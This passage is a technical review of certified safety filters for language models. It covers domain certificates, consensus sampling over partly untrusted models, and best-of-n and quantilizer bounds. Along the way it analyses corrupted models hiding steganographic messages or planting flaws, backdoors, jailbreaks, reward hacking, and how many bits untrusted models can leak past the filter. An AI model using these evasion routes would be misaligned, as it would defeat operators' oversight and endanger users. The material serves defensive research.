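Zhang and colleagues also repeated the PubMedQA@ε test, which counts the questions that Llama gets right and the filter lets through at a chosen certificate. Without a filter, Llama scored 72.5%.

| Guide model | $\epsilon=10^{-5}$ | $\epsilon=10^{-10}$ |
|---|---|---|
| VALID, 200,000 examples | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| NPO | 32.3% | 14.3% |
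| DPO | 28.5% | 13.2% |
| Classifier | 72.4% | 72.4% |

In its own paper, VALID scored 66.7% and 47.7%, slightly higher than gradient ascent does here. The working model doesn't explain the drop, since its unfiltered score was almost the same in both papers. VALID's guide also still rejected 92% of the off-topic answers from the datasets and 2.7% of the medical ones. The cutoff was 4.8, close to the 5.35 that Emde and colleagues found best.

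The most likely cause is a different forbidden set. The certificate depends on the worst text in that set, so one text can lower $k$ for every medical answer. Emde and colleagues used only cleaned SQuAD answers of at least 10 tokens. Zhang and colleagues do not say which texts they used for their certified scores. Their other tests include chatbot conversations, and they describe a minimum length only for SQuAD.

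Suppose the set contains a five-token greeting to which VALID's guide gives a probability of $10^{-11}$. Keeping its ceiling at $10^{-5}$ requires

$$k=\tfrac{1}{5}\log_2\frac{10^{-5}}{10^{-11}}\approx4.0,$$

and keeping it at $10^{-10}$ requires $k\approx0.7$, which is too low for most medical answers to pass. For a 200-token text, the same change in $\epsilon$ would lower $k$ by only 0.08. The collapse from 31.8% to 0.4% therefore suggests that a short text set the threshold, perhaps one that no operator would mind releasing.

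The choice of guide may also have contributed. Emde and colleagues released two versions, one trained on the dataset's answers and one on Llama's, and Zhang and colleagues do not say which they tested. Either way, a score at a given $\epsilon$ can't be interpreted without the list of forbidden texts, and the two papers' scores are not comparable.

### What a classifier can certify

The classifier's score of 72.4% at both levels looks like a nearly free guarantee. To see what it guarantees, replace VALID's limit with any function $\tau(y)$ that doesn't depend on the prompt, and reject an answer whenever $L(y\mid x)>\tau(y)$. The proof for VALID still works and gives

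$$M(y\mid x)\le T\,\tau(y).$$

That proof doesn't require the guide to be a probability distribution, so the per-string bound holds for any score, including a classifier's.

A blocklist is the extreme case, with $\tau(y)=0$ for each off-topic test text and $\tau(y)=1$ for everything else. The system then has a domain certificate of $\epsilon=0$ on that test set and keeps Llama's full 72.5%, but it would still release tax advice in any wording not on the list. A certificate over a finite set of texts can't distinguish this blocklist from a guide that detects off-topic text in general.

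A probability distribution provides some protection beyond the list because its probabilities can't add up to more than 1. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{250}$ possible texts of 50 tokens. At $k=5.35$ and with one attempt, at most about $10^{90}$ of them can have a ceiling above $10^{-10}$, whatever the guide has learned. This limit is weak, since $10^{90}$ texts can include a great many harmful ones. A classifier has no such limit, because it can give a score of 0.99 to any number of texts.

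This also removes the useful form of the event bound. An operator can still sum $T\,\tau(y)$ over a forbidden set, but the sum no longer corresponds to the probability that some model writes a forbidden text. The operator can't estimate the sum by sampling from the guide, because a classifier doesn't generate text.

Zhang and colleagues do not explain how VALID's formula uses the classifier's output, and the cutoffs in their appendix don't make this clear. If $G(y)$ is the classifier's probability that an answer is medical, it can't exceed 1. At $k=-1.1$, the filter would then reject every answer whose tokens have an average probability (geometric mean) above 0.47 under the working model, even if the answer was clearly medical. At $k=12.8$, it could reject a 50-token answer only if the classifier's probability was below about $10^{-193}$. That is implausibly small, so the formula probably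 uses the raw output in some other way, perhaps in place of the log probability per token.

The size of the certified improvement mostly reflects that unexplained scale. The median log constriction ratio was 3,217 for the classifier on dataset answers. When Zhang and colleagues built the classifier from Qwen3-0.6B, a smaller model from Alibaba, the median log ratio rose seventeenfold to 54,580, even though the classifier caught off-topic answers about equally well.

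The 72.4% is still good evidence that the classifier separates PubMedQA answers from the off-topic texts in the test. But it is evidence about a classifier's accuracy, and an attacker needs only an off-topic wording that the classifier takes for medical. An operator who wants both kinds of protection could require an answer to pass the classifier and also a likelihood test against an ordinary language model with a fixed cap $c$. If $A$ is the set of texts that the classifier accepts, the system satisfies

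$$M(F\mid x)\le T\,c\,G(F\cap A),$$

where $G$ is now the language model. The classifier reduces the bound by removing forbidden texts from the sum, and the language model keeps the sum meaningful.

### What gradient ascent does to unfamiliar text

PRISM-GA avoids that problem because its guide is still a language model, with probabilities that add up to 1. Lowering the probability of some texts must therefore raise that of others, or as *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) puts it, probability "can only be displaced". Training on medical answers is supposed to shift the displaced probability toward such answers, but nothing directly controls the probability of off-topic texts outside the training set.

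Research on unlearning shows how this can go wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, applied gradient ascent to Llama 3.2 1B, the model that PRISM starts from, to make it forget facts about invented authors. At first, probability moved from the original answers to likely alternatives, which tended to be rewordings of the same facts. Later the model collapsed and answered a question by repeating the word "always". Using NPO instead prevented the collapse, but the model still produced rewordings. When asked which language one author wrote in, it no longer gave its original sentence but still answered English.

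A guide only scores text, so it can be useful even if it could no longer write a sensible sentence. Rewordings matter more, because a higher $G(y)$ raises the ceiling. But unfamiliar text can also lose probability. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), pushing down an output that is already unlikely tends to drain probability from nearly all the alternatives and concentrate it on the most likely one. This would help the filter reject unseen off-topic text, but could also make it refuse good medical answers in an unfamiliar style. Zhang and colleagues took all their medical questions from PubMedQA, so they did not test this. VALID had done poorly on medical exam questions from another source.

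PRISM's results suggest that gradient ascent made most off-topic texts far less likely but missed some. The median log constriction ratio on dataset answers was 14,997. If every off-topic test text had been constricted that much, tightening $\epsilon$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-10}$ would have barely lowered the certified score. But the score fell by 20 points, so at least one text in the forbidden set must have kept a far higher probability than the typical one.

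The high cutoffs in the mathematics tests make such gaps serious. At $k=149.2$, a text has a ceiling below 1 only if its tokens have an average probability below about $10^{-45}$ under the guide. By comparison, guessing uniformly among 100,000 tokens would give each a probability of $10^{-5}$. The guarantee therefore covers only texts that training has made extraordinarily unlikely, and an attacker can look for others. A lower cutoff would cover more texts, but the filter would also refuse more medical answers, as the certified scores show.

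## Consensus sampling: several models, some of them untrusted

VALID and PRISM need a reference model that the operator trusts. An operator may have several capable models from different developers and believe that most of them are safe, without knowing which. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a method for combining such a group into a system nearly as safe as the group's safest members. The method releases an answer only when enough of the models could plausibly have written it.

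### Harm that nobody can find by looking

The method targets harm that inspection of the output can miss. A picture of a cat may carry a secret message in its pixels (steganography). A program that does what the user asked may contain a security flaw that the model planted.

Fred Cohen showed in 1987 that no program can recognise every computer virus. Zamir showed in 2024 that a language model can hide any message in its text so that no efficient test can distinguish the text from the model's ordinary output. Other researchers have built encodings that an editor can't remove without changing what the text means. Kalai and colleagues stress that these limits apply to every inspector, including a superintelligent one. They concede that rewording a text often destroys a hidden message in practice, although newer schemes can survive it.

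Probabilities offer another way to detect a hidden message. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Kalai (2025) points out that a person who draws a cat can't calculate how likely they were to draw exactly that cat, but a generative model can. To send a message, a corrupted model has to make the outputs that carry it more likely than an honest model would. Comparing the two models' probabilities reveals this excess, even if the picture looks normal.

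As in any likelihood filter, the output must be drawn from the reported probabilities. The operator can ensure this for a language model by using its own program to draw each token from those probabilities. Kalai and colleagues exclude models that can misreport their probabilities.

### The algorithm

The operator supplies $k$ models, a number $s$ of them that it assumes to be safe, and a number of rounds $R$. For a given prompt, let $p_i(y)$ be the probability of output $y$ under model $i$, and let $p_{(1)}(y)\le p_{(2)}(y)\le\dots\le p_{(k)}(y)$ be the same $k$ numbers in increasing order. In each round the program picks one of the models at random, draws a candidate $y$ from it, and has all $k$ models score the candidate. It then releases $y$ with probability

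$$\frac{\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i(y)},$$

which is the mean of the $s$ smallest probabilities divided by the mean of all of them. If $R$ rounds pass without a release, the system abstains.

This is the smooth acceptance rule with a mixture of all the models as the working model. The program computes the standard separately for each output, from the $s$ models that assign that output the lowest probabilities, so no single model serves as the reference. With $s=1$ the standard is the smallest probability, as in CP-Δ. With $s=k$ the fraction is always 1, and the system returns an answer from a randomly chosen model.

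Kalai and colleagues arrived at the rule by first considering the median. If most of the models are safe, a corrupted minority can't move an output's median probability outside the range of probabilities the safe models assign it. But nobody knows how to sample efficiently from the rescaled median. Its safety also depends on how much the safe models agree, which the operator can't measure without knowing which models are safe. Consensus sampling avoids both difficulties by abstaining when agreement is too low.

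### Why the risk stays low

Let $m(y)$ be the mean of the $s$ smallest probabilities that the models assign to $y$. In each round, the program draws $y$ with its average probability across all $k$ models, then accepts it with probability $m(y)$ divided by that average. The average cancels, so one round releases $y$ with probability exactly $m(y)$. Over $R$ rounds, the probability of releasing $y$ is at most $R\,m(y)$.

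Now take any set $U$ of unsafe outputs, and let $S$ be the $s$ models least likely to produce something in $U$. For each output, the mean of the $s$ smallest probabilities can't exceed the mean over the models in $S$. If $q$ is the system's output distribution, then

$$q(U)\le R\sum_{y\in U}m(y)\le R\sum_{y\in U}\frac1s\sum_{i\in S}p_i(y)=R\cdot\frac1s\sum_{i\in S}p_i(U).$$

The system's risk is therefore at most $R$ times the average risk of the safest $s$ models. Kalai and colleagues call a system *R*-robust if this bound holds for every set $U$. This event bound holds even if nobody has defined $U$.

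The comparison has to use the average. The paper's first version compared the ranks one at a time and wrongly assumed that the second-smallest probabilities of the outputs in $U$ add up to at most the second-smallest probability of $U$. With two models, one that always answers a and one that always answers b, the second-smallest probabilities of a and b are both 1, so they add up to 2, but the probability of $U$ can't exceed 1. The revised version corrects the proof.

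Suppose an operator has three models and assumes that two are safe. Models A and B are in fact safe. Model C usually produces X, a program with a planted flaw.

| Output | A | B | C | Chance of being drawn | Mean of the two smallest | Chance of acceptance | Released within four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.434 |
| b | 0.399 | 0.697 | 0 | 0.365 | 0.1995 | 0.55 | 0.433 |
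| X | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.9 | 0.301 | 0.002 | 0.0066 | 0.0043 |
| No answer | | | | | | | 0.128 |

A model picked at random would produce X 30% of the time. Consensus sampling draws X just as often but accepts about one in 150 of those draws. The average risk of A and B is 0.002, so the bound for four rounds is 4 × 0.002 = 0.008. The actual risk is 0.0043, which is 0.002 times the average number of rounds, 2.17.

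The result depends on the choice of $s$. If B were corrupted too and also produced X with probability 0.9, a single round would release X with probability 0.45, since the two smallest probabilities would be 0.001 and 0.9. Setting $s=1$ would keep the risk at 0.001 per round, but one bad model could then block the other models' answers. If C always answered X, neither a nor b could ever pass, and the system would abstain almost every time.

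### How often the system abstains

Each round succeeds with probability $Z=\sum_y m(y)$, so the abstention rate after $R$ rounds is exactly $(1-Z)^R$. In the example, $Z$ is 0.4015, which gives 60% abstention after one round and 13% after four.

If most of the models are safe, a corrupted model can lower $Z$ only by a limited amount. With two safe models out of three, the two smallest probabilities include at least one from a safe model, so the second smallest is at least as large as the smaller of the two safe ones. Summing over all outputs gives $Z\ge\Delta/2$, where $\Delta$ is the overlap of the two safe models. If that overlap is 0.2, the system abstains with probability at most $0.9^R$ after $R$ rounds, whatever the third model does. This limit is 35% for ten rounds and falls below 1% at 44 rounds. With 44 rounds, the bound on the risk is 44 times the safe models' average risk.

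The general result requires $s>k/2$. Let $\Delta^*$ be the largest overlap among any $k-s+1$ of the safe models, so that this smaller group outnumbers the untrusted models by one. Then

$$q(\text{no answer})\le\left(1-\frac{\Delta^*}{s}\right)^R.$$

If eight of ten models are safe, it is enough for three of those eight to agree. The safety bound requires only $s$ safe models, even if they are a minority, but a safe majority matters for getting an answer.

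Kalai and colleagues also prove that no system can have a smaller worst-case multiplier without abstaining more often. The worst case here is over all the ways in which $s$ of the models might be the safe ones. A system that always answers has a multiplier of at least $1/Z$, which is 2.5 in the example, a million if $Z$ is one in a million, and infinite if the models never agree.

### How much a hidden message can carry

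For steganography, $U$ is the set of outputs that decode to a particular secret message. Suppose the message has 20 bits and an honest model's outputs decode to it by accident once in $2^{20}$ times, or about once in a million. With $R=4$, the system then produces such an output at most four times in a million, even if every untrusted model encodes the message in every output.

A second argument limits the total information that the untrusted models can convey through the output. Suppose someone draws $R$ candidates from the safe models alone and hands them to an adversary, who picks one or abstains. Kalai and colleagues show that for any set of untrusted models, some way of making this choice exactly reproduces consensus sampling's output distribution. The untrusted models therefore have no more influence than someone picking one of $R+1$ options, which conveys at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits,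 or 1 bit for one round and 2.3 bits for four.

The single-round figure isn't zero because a corrupted model that can make the system answer or abstain can send one bit each time. The limit also applies to each call separately, so at 2.3 bits per call, 28 calls are enough in principle to leak a 64-bit encryption key.

### The tests by Kalai and colleagues

One of the two experiments Kalai and colleagues ran was a synthetic test with 64-bit messages, a length at which the guarantee is strong. If an honest model's outputs decode to every 64-bit message equally often, each message has probability $2^{-64}$, and four rounds raise the upper bound only to $2^{-62}$.

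The other used Janus-Pro, an open model from DeepSeek that generates images token by token, on 30 prompts. The system abstained 37% of the time with one round and never with four, and it released no hidden message. These figures fit the formula. If every prompt had the same $Z$ of 0.63, the system would abstain about 2% of the time with four rounds, which is roughly half a prompt out of 30.

Kalai and colleagues call the image test a sanity check, and it can't support much more than that. Seeing no hidden message in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 10%, so the theorem is much stronger evidence of safety than the experiment. A $Z$ of 0.63 is also very high for whole images, which can vary in so many ways. Models trained separately by different companies would probably agree far less. The test confirms that the algorithm behaves as predicted when the overlap is large, but it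 doesn't show whether an operator could find models that overlap this much.

### Short answers and long ones

In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tested consensus sampling on language models with known faults. They fine-tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba to sort short requests by what the user wanted and to answer medical questions. Some copies learned from harmful medical answers and the others from good ones. Each test combined four copies and allowed up to 20 rounds per request.

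| Models in the group | Assumed safe ($s$) | Short requests answered | Medical questions answered | Harmful medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 harmful, 3 good | 1 | 326 of 360 | 2 of 80 | 0 |
| 2 harmful, 2 good | 1 | 321 of 360 | 1 of 80 | 0 |
| 3 harmful, 1 good | 1 | 325 of 360 | 1 of 80 | 0 |
| 1 harmful, 3 good | 3 | 360 of 360 | 78 of 80 | 1 |

The short requests had brief answers in a fixed format, and all four models usually agreed on them. The medical answers were free text, and with $s=1$ the system almost never released one.

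Raising $s$ to 3 changed this because an answer then needs only two models to give it nonzero probability. If two of the four give it equal probability and the others give it none, the rule accepts it two times out of three. But the three good models were trained on the same data and differed only in random seed, so they overlapped unusually well. The guarantee was also weak. Tested separately, the good models gave harmful answers to 4.2% of the medical questions on average, and multiplying that rate by the 20 rounds gives a bound of 83%, compared with an observed rate of about 1%.

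Long answers cause trouble because small differences between models compound and reduce their overlap. Suppose two models differ only in one punctuation choice, where the first uses a dash 70% of the time and the second 30%. Their overlap is 0.6 for one such choice, 0.05 for 21 independent choices, and about 0.00003 for 101. Kalai and colleagues note that the overlap may fall more slowly, since a good model tends to continue whatever convention the text already uses. If both models always did so, only the first choice would matter and the overlap would stay at 0.6.

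Kalai and colleagues nevertheless describe small overlap between models as a crucial limitation, and note that Vyas and colleagues found little overlap even between models trained in the same way. One remedy is to use only short, tightly specified outputs, such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas. Another is to steer all the models toward a common way of answering. For example, the large models could each write a short hint for a small, less capable model that is unlikely to hide anything, and the small model would write the answer. The large models could also check its answer at the end. Kalai and colleagues leave testing these ideas to future work.

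The operator can also loosen the rule by multiplying the acceptance probability by $2^L$, up to a maximum of 1, where $L$ is the slack in bits. This slack has the same role as the cap in the copyright filters. It raises the risk bound by the same factor and allows $L$ more bits to leak. If the overlap is $2^{-15}$, 15 bits of slack still leave a strong guarantee against a 64-bit message. If the overlap is $2^{-100}$, the operator needs about 100 bits of slack, and the bound for that message rises above 1.

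### Agreement on each token

Narang and colleagues prefer to require agreement at each token, which avoids abstention. In one test, they taught two models to end every answer with a joke, but taught one to begin with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". Whole-answer consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests, with up to 64 rounds for each, because each model hardly ever used the other's opening word. A decoder that took the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each token, then rescaled the results to sum to one, kept the joke in 305 of 320 answers and never produced either opening word.

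Like token-level CP-Δ, that decoder has no bound for the whole answer. When three of the four medical models were harmful, it gave harmful answers to 13 of 80 questions. A second decoder gave 3 harmful answers. It started from the base model, before any fine-tuning, and changed a token's probability only if all four fine-tuned models had moved it in the same direction. The improvement depends on a base model that the operator is willing to fall back on, so this version again has a trusted reference.

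### When the safe models fail too

Like the earlier event bounds, this one helps only if the safe models' own risk is tiny. Kalai gives the example of a model that attackers can jailbreak 5% of the time. A tenfold multiplier turns this into a bound of 50%. But an honest model should almost never plant a security flaw or a secret message, so the bound for those risks is still very small after multiplying by ten.

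For the same reason, consensus sampling should protect better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that someone has trained into a model, and an attacker has to plant the same one in more than $k-s$ of the models to get past consensus sampling. A jailbreak needs no access to training, and some jailbreak prompts work on many models at once. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect little protection against jailbreaks until the individual models resist them better.

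Models also share ordinary mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured how often four models from different families were right when they all gave the same answer. Unanimous answers were correct 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 (competition mathematics), but only 77% on GPQA (graduate-level science) and 70% on MMLU-Pro (a broader exam). The study compared final answers instead of probabilities, but a mistake to which every model assigns high probability would easily pass consensus sampling. This would be a serious problem for code if all the models had learned the same insecure pattern from the same public examples.

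The risk also grows with the number of calls. If the safe models insert a flaw in one of every trillion answers, a system with $R=4$ may do so in up to four, which gives a probability of up to 0.4% of at least one flaw in a billion calls. If the safe models' rate is one in a million, the same billion calls could contain 4,000 flaws. A corrupted model might also spread a harmful plan over many answers that are each harmless. The guarantee doesn't cover such a plan, because it depends only on whether each single answer is safe or unsafe. Kalai and colleagues leave longer interactions, including those with autonomous agents, as an open problem.

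### Reliable Consensus Sampling

Reliable Consensus Sampling (RCS), proposed in December 2025, never abstains. It starts with the same $R$ rounds but keeps every rejected candidate and its acceptance probability. If all the rounds fail, it shortlists up to $s$ candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities. It then adds up the $k-s$ largest probabilities that the models gave each shortlisted candidate and releases the candidate with the largest sum.

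The method's designers tested it on simulated groups of models. The safe members used output distributions from small Qwen models, and the unsafe members used altered versions of them. When setting $s$, the designers assumed that just over half of the models were safe. The table gives averages over many group sizes and numbers of rounds.

| Situation | Consensus sampling: answers from safe models | Consensus sampling: abstentions | RCS: answers from safe models |
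|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models in the minority | 20% | 72% | 83% |
| Half of the models unsafe | 16% | 73% | 81% |
| Unsafe models collude | 1% | 83% | 68% |

The percentages are shares of all requests, so every abstention counts against consensus sampling. When the unsafe models were in the minority, it answered 28% of requests, and roughly 72% of those answers came from safe models. The advantage of RCS is much smaller among answered requests.

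The measure also records which model drew an answer, which is weak evidence of whether the answer is harmful. In the three-model example, C sometimes proposes the harmless answer a, which the system is right to release. Consensus sampling limits harmful content whichever model proposed it. The 17% of RCS answers that came from unsafe models included some that had failed every round of the test, and the limit no longer applies to those.

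RCS therefore loses the guarantee that its risk is at most $R$ times the safe models' risk. Its designers prove a different limit, but the optimality result of Kalai and colleagues implies that a system that always answers can't have a worst-case multiplier below $1/Z$. The last step of RCS can even favour a corrupted model. Suppose three models never agree on anything and $s=2$, so every candidate has an acceptance probability of zero. Consensus sampling would abstain, but RCS ranks its shortlist by the largest probability that any single model gave each candidate. An uncorrupted model spreads its probability over a vast number of possible wordings, while a corrupted model can give one harmful text a probability of 1, so RCS chooses that text if it reaches the shortlist.

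In a compromise version, the system flips a coin after $R$ failures and either abstains or releases a shortlisted candidate. Another extension uses unsafe answers discovered after release to flag the models that had given them a high probability. In the simulations, about 90% of the flagged models were unsafe. This method requires that no model can deny or change the probabilities it reported earlier. Someone must also discover the harm, which may never happen if the answer contains a well-hidden message or a planted flaw.

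## Choosing the best of several samples from the reference model

An operator can also avoid using untrusted models to write answers. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the reference model writes $n$ answers and the system releases the one with the highest score. The score usually comes from a reward model, which developers train on human judgements to predict how good an answer is. The operator doesn't have to trust the score, because it only determines which of the reference model's answers the system releases.

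### A ceiling that holds for any score

If the system releases a text from the forbidden set $F$, at least one of the $n$ samples was in $F$. Therefore

$$M(F\mid x)\le 1-\big(1-G(F\mid x)\big)^n\le n\,G(F\mid x).$$

This bound on events holds even if an attacker wrote the score, because the proof assumes nothing about the score. The method never computes a likelihood, so it also works with a reference model that returns only text. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves the matching bound for single strings: no output becomes more than $n$ times as probable as under the reference model. The max divergence from the reference model is therefore at most $\log_2 n$ bits, which is 6 bits for $n=64$.

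Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL divergence of the best-of-$n$ distribution from the reference model is at most $\ln n-(n-1)/n$ nats, or 4.6 bits for $n=64$. Earlier papers had treated this formula as exact. But if the reference model has only two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds 1 bit, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases.

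A quantilizer draws at random from the top fraction $q$ of the reference model's outputs, ranked by score. Jessica Taylor proposed it as a safer alternative to systems that maximise a score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, gives the example of a maximiser that trades shares for profit and crashes the market because its score ignores crashes. Restricting $G$ to a set with total probability $q$ multiplies each probability in that set by $1/q$ and sets the rest to zero, so

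$$M(F\mid x)\le \frac{G(F\mid x)}{q}.$$

Suppose the reference model gives a certain kind of harmful answer once in a million answers. The last column of the table gives the chance that the selected answer scores higher than a new sample from the reference model, assuming ties are rare.

| Selection | Ceiling on the event | Chance of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10^{-6}$ | 50% |
| Best of 64 | $6.4\times10^{-5}$ | 98.5% |
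| Quantilizer, $q=1/64$ | $6.4\times10^{-5}$ | 99.2% |
| Quantilizer, $q=0.01$ | $10^{-4}$ | 99.5% |

With best-of-64, the probability of a harmful output comes close to its upper bound only if the score ranks the harmful outputs at the very top. With a quantilizer, they need only rank somewhere in the top fraction. If the score is unrelated to the harm, the probability stays at one in a million.

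When neither method can raise an output's probability to more than 64 times its probability under the reference model, the quantilizer gets a higher expected score than best-of-64. It applies the full ratio of 64 to everything in its top fraction, while best-of-64 approaches that ratio only for the highest-rated outputs. The LessWrong essay *when to use quantilization* sets out Taylor's general result that no other rule with the same ratio limit has a higher expected score than the quantilizer. A rule that raises some output's probability by a factor of $t$ cannot guarantee less than $t$ times the reference model's expected harm, since all the harm might lie in that output.

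*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) reviews a variant that adds the reference model's log probability to the score. The added term doesn't create such a limit, because a system that maximised the combined score over all texts would still release the same text every time, however rare it was under the reference model. When the system chooses among $n$ samples, the limit depends only on $n$.

No program can list the top 1% of all possible texts. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, independently derive the same selection rule and approximate it by drawing many samples and picking at random among the best. With 1,000 samples and $q=0.01$, the program picks one of the ten highest-rated. On average, $1{,}000\,G(F\mid x)$ of the samples are forbidden, and each has at most a one-in-ten chance of release, so the probability of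 releasing a forbidden text is still at most $100\,G(F\mid x)$, with no added error from the approximation.

### When the score is wrong

Suppose one in every 1,000 of the reference model's answers is worthless but gets the highest score. Best-of-64 returns such an answer 6% of the time, best-of-1,000 returns one 63% of the time, and best-of-8,192 almost always does. Researchers call selecting these answers reward hacking. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ returns a worthless answer about 10% of the time, however many samples it draws.

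Huang and colleagues use the ratio limit to bound this kind of failure. Let $\varepsilon$ be the score's root-mean-square error on answers from the reference model. Selection makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely, so the mean squared error on selected answers is at most $n\varepsilon^2$, and the score overrates them by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ on average. On a scale from 0 to 1 with $\varepsilon=0.05$, that is 0.4 for $n=64$. At $n=400$ the bound is uninformative because it reaches 1, the full range of the scale.

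If $n$ is too small, the samples may not include a good answer. Huang and colleagues prove that even with the best choice of $n$, best-of-$n$ can fall short of a good comparison model by an amount of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best methods reduce this gap to order $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon=0.01$, the gaps are about 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Their own algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, has one setting for the number of samples, $N$, and another, $\beta$, for how far the output may move from the reference model. It gives each answer with score $\hat r(y)$ a target likelihood ratio of

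$$w(y)=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right).$$

The program draws $N$ answers and finds the $\lambda$ at which their ratios $w(y)$ average 1. It then draws again and accepts each answer with probability $w(y)/W$, where $W$ is the ratio for the highest possible score. It returns the first accepted answer, or one more draw from the reference model if it accepts none of the $N$. This is rejection sampling with the reference model as the proposal distribution. For scores between 0 and 1, $W$ is at most about $1+1/\beta$.

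Here is an example with $\beta=0.2$, for which $\lambda=0.28$:

| Answers | Score | Reference model | Target ratio | InferenceTimePessimism | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rated | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| Middling | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.64 | 0.001 |
| Top-rated | 1.0 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.36 | 0.999 |

If the top-rated answers are worthless, best-of-64 almost always returns one of them. InferenceTimePessimism does so 36% of the time, and drawing more samples doesn't increase that rate. Replacing its penalty with a KL penalty, which is common in fine-tuning, would allow the ratio between an answer's probability of being returned and its probability under the reference model to grow exponentially in $1/\beta$.

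Huang and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics problems. Their reference model was Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and they drew 8,192 samples from it for each problem. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with the reference model alone. GSM8K contains school problems, and MATH contains harder ones.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-$n$ | GSM8K, InferenceTimePessimism | MATH, best-of-$n$ | MATH, InferenceTimePessimism |
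|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-$n$ did worse on GSM8K than no selection, and InferenceTimePessimism prevented this loss. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the new method, because Huang and colleagues tuned $\beta$ but kept $n$ at 8,192. Sriraman and Block (Block also worked on the earlier paper) point out that best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $n$ mostly did better.

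They also prove that well-tuned best-of-$n$ is optimal for win rate, up to a logarithmic factor. Win rate is how often the selected answer is better than one from the reference model. Their quantilizer-like rule matches this performance without getting worse as the number of samples grows. But win rate is a poor measure of rare disasters, because a catastrophic answer counts as one loss, the same as a slightly clumsy one. The event ceiling is more informative for such risks.

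*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) criticises InferenceTimePessimism as too conservative because it rejects better answers that are only slightly unusual. The paper's alternative kept improving on GSM8K as $n$ grew, but it is still a form of best-of-$n$, so the general upper bound on harmful events rises with every added sample.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a softer choice among the samples on models that control robots, and it helped only modestly. Without steering, the controller completed its task safely 43.8% of the time. With 75 samples, the better selection settings gained 8 to 9 percentage points, but choosing almost at random lost most of that gain.

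Some systems use one score to check answers for safety and another to choose the best answer among those that pass. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies cases in which the released answer is still unsafe. If $A$ is the set of answers that pass the check, the upper bound becomes $n\,G(F\cap A\mid x)$. How much the check tightens the bound depends on how rarely the reference model produces unsafe answers that pass.

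### What the reference model can't already do

The limit on how much best-of-n sampling can raise an output's probability also applies to good answers. If the reference model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-64 solves it at most 0.64% of the time, even with a perfect scoring function. A 50% chance of solving it would take about 6,900 samples.

In general, a max divergence of 10 bits requires about a thousand samples, and 20 bits about a million. Sriraman and Block prove that no selection method can avoid this exponential growth, up to logarithmic factors. The medical filter in VALID allowed 267 bits for a 50-token answer, far more than selection could reach with any feasible number of samples. Selection can have a small, meaningful ratio only because the reference model generates the samples, so that model must already be good at the task.

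Selecting at each step of a task can move the output distribution much further from the reference model than selecting among whole attempts. Suppose a task has ten steps and the reference model gets each right 10% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the task is $10^{-10}$, and choosing the best of 64 whole attempts raises that only to about $6.4 \times 10^{-9}$. Choosing the best of 64 samples at every step, with a perfect score, succeeds 98.8% of the time. But each selection can make an output up to 64 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and over ten steps these limits multiply to $64^{10}$, or about $10^{18}$. A harmful plan spread over the ten steps could therefore go from practically impossible to likely. Taylor likewise found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

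### Prompts on which the reference model misbehaves

A reference model that writes the answer has to see the prompt, unlike the one in VALID, so the upper bound $n\,G(F\mid x)$ rises on any prompt that makes the model more likely to produce a harmful answer. If a jailbreak prompt gets a harmful answer 5% of the time, the bound for $n=64$ is 3.2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. If the score used to choose among the samples ranked harmful answers above harmless ones, the system would release a harmful answer 96% of the time.

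A score that reliably ranked harmful answers last would instead make the system much safer than the reference model, because the system would return a harmful answer only if all 64 samples were harmful. Safety on such prompts depends entirely on the score, even though the ceiling was supposed to remove the need to trust it. Attackers can also use the same procedure with their own score, and Beirami and colleagues cite work that uses best-of-$n$ as an effective jailbreak.

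Common mistakes cause similar trouble without an attacker. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the exact effect of selection on a small set of possible outputs. When the score overrated an output that the base model already produced often, selection made the true quality worse than the base model's. A ratio limit can't prevent this, because a common output needs only a small increase in probability to become dominant.

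### Setting the cap from a safe model's record

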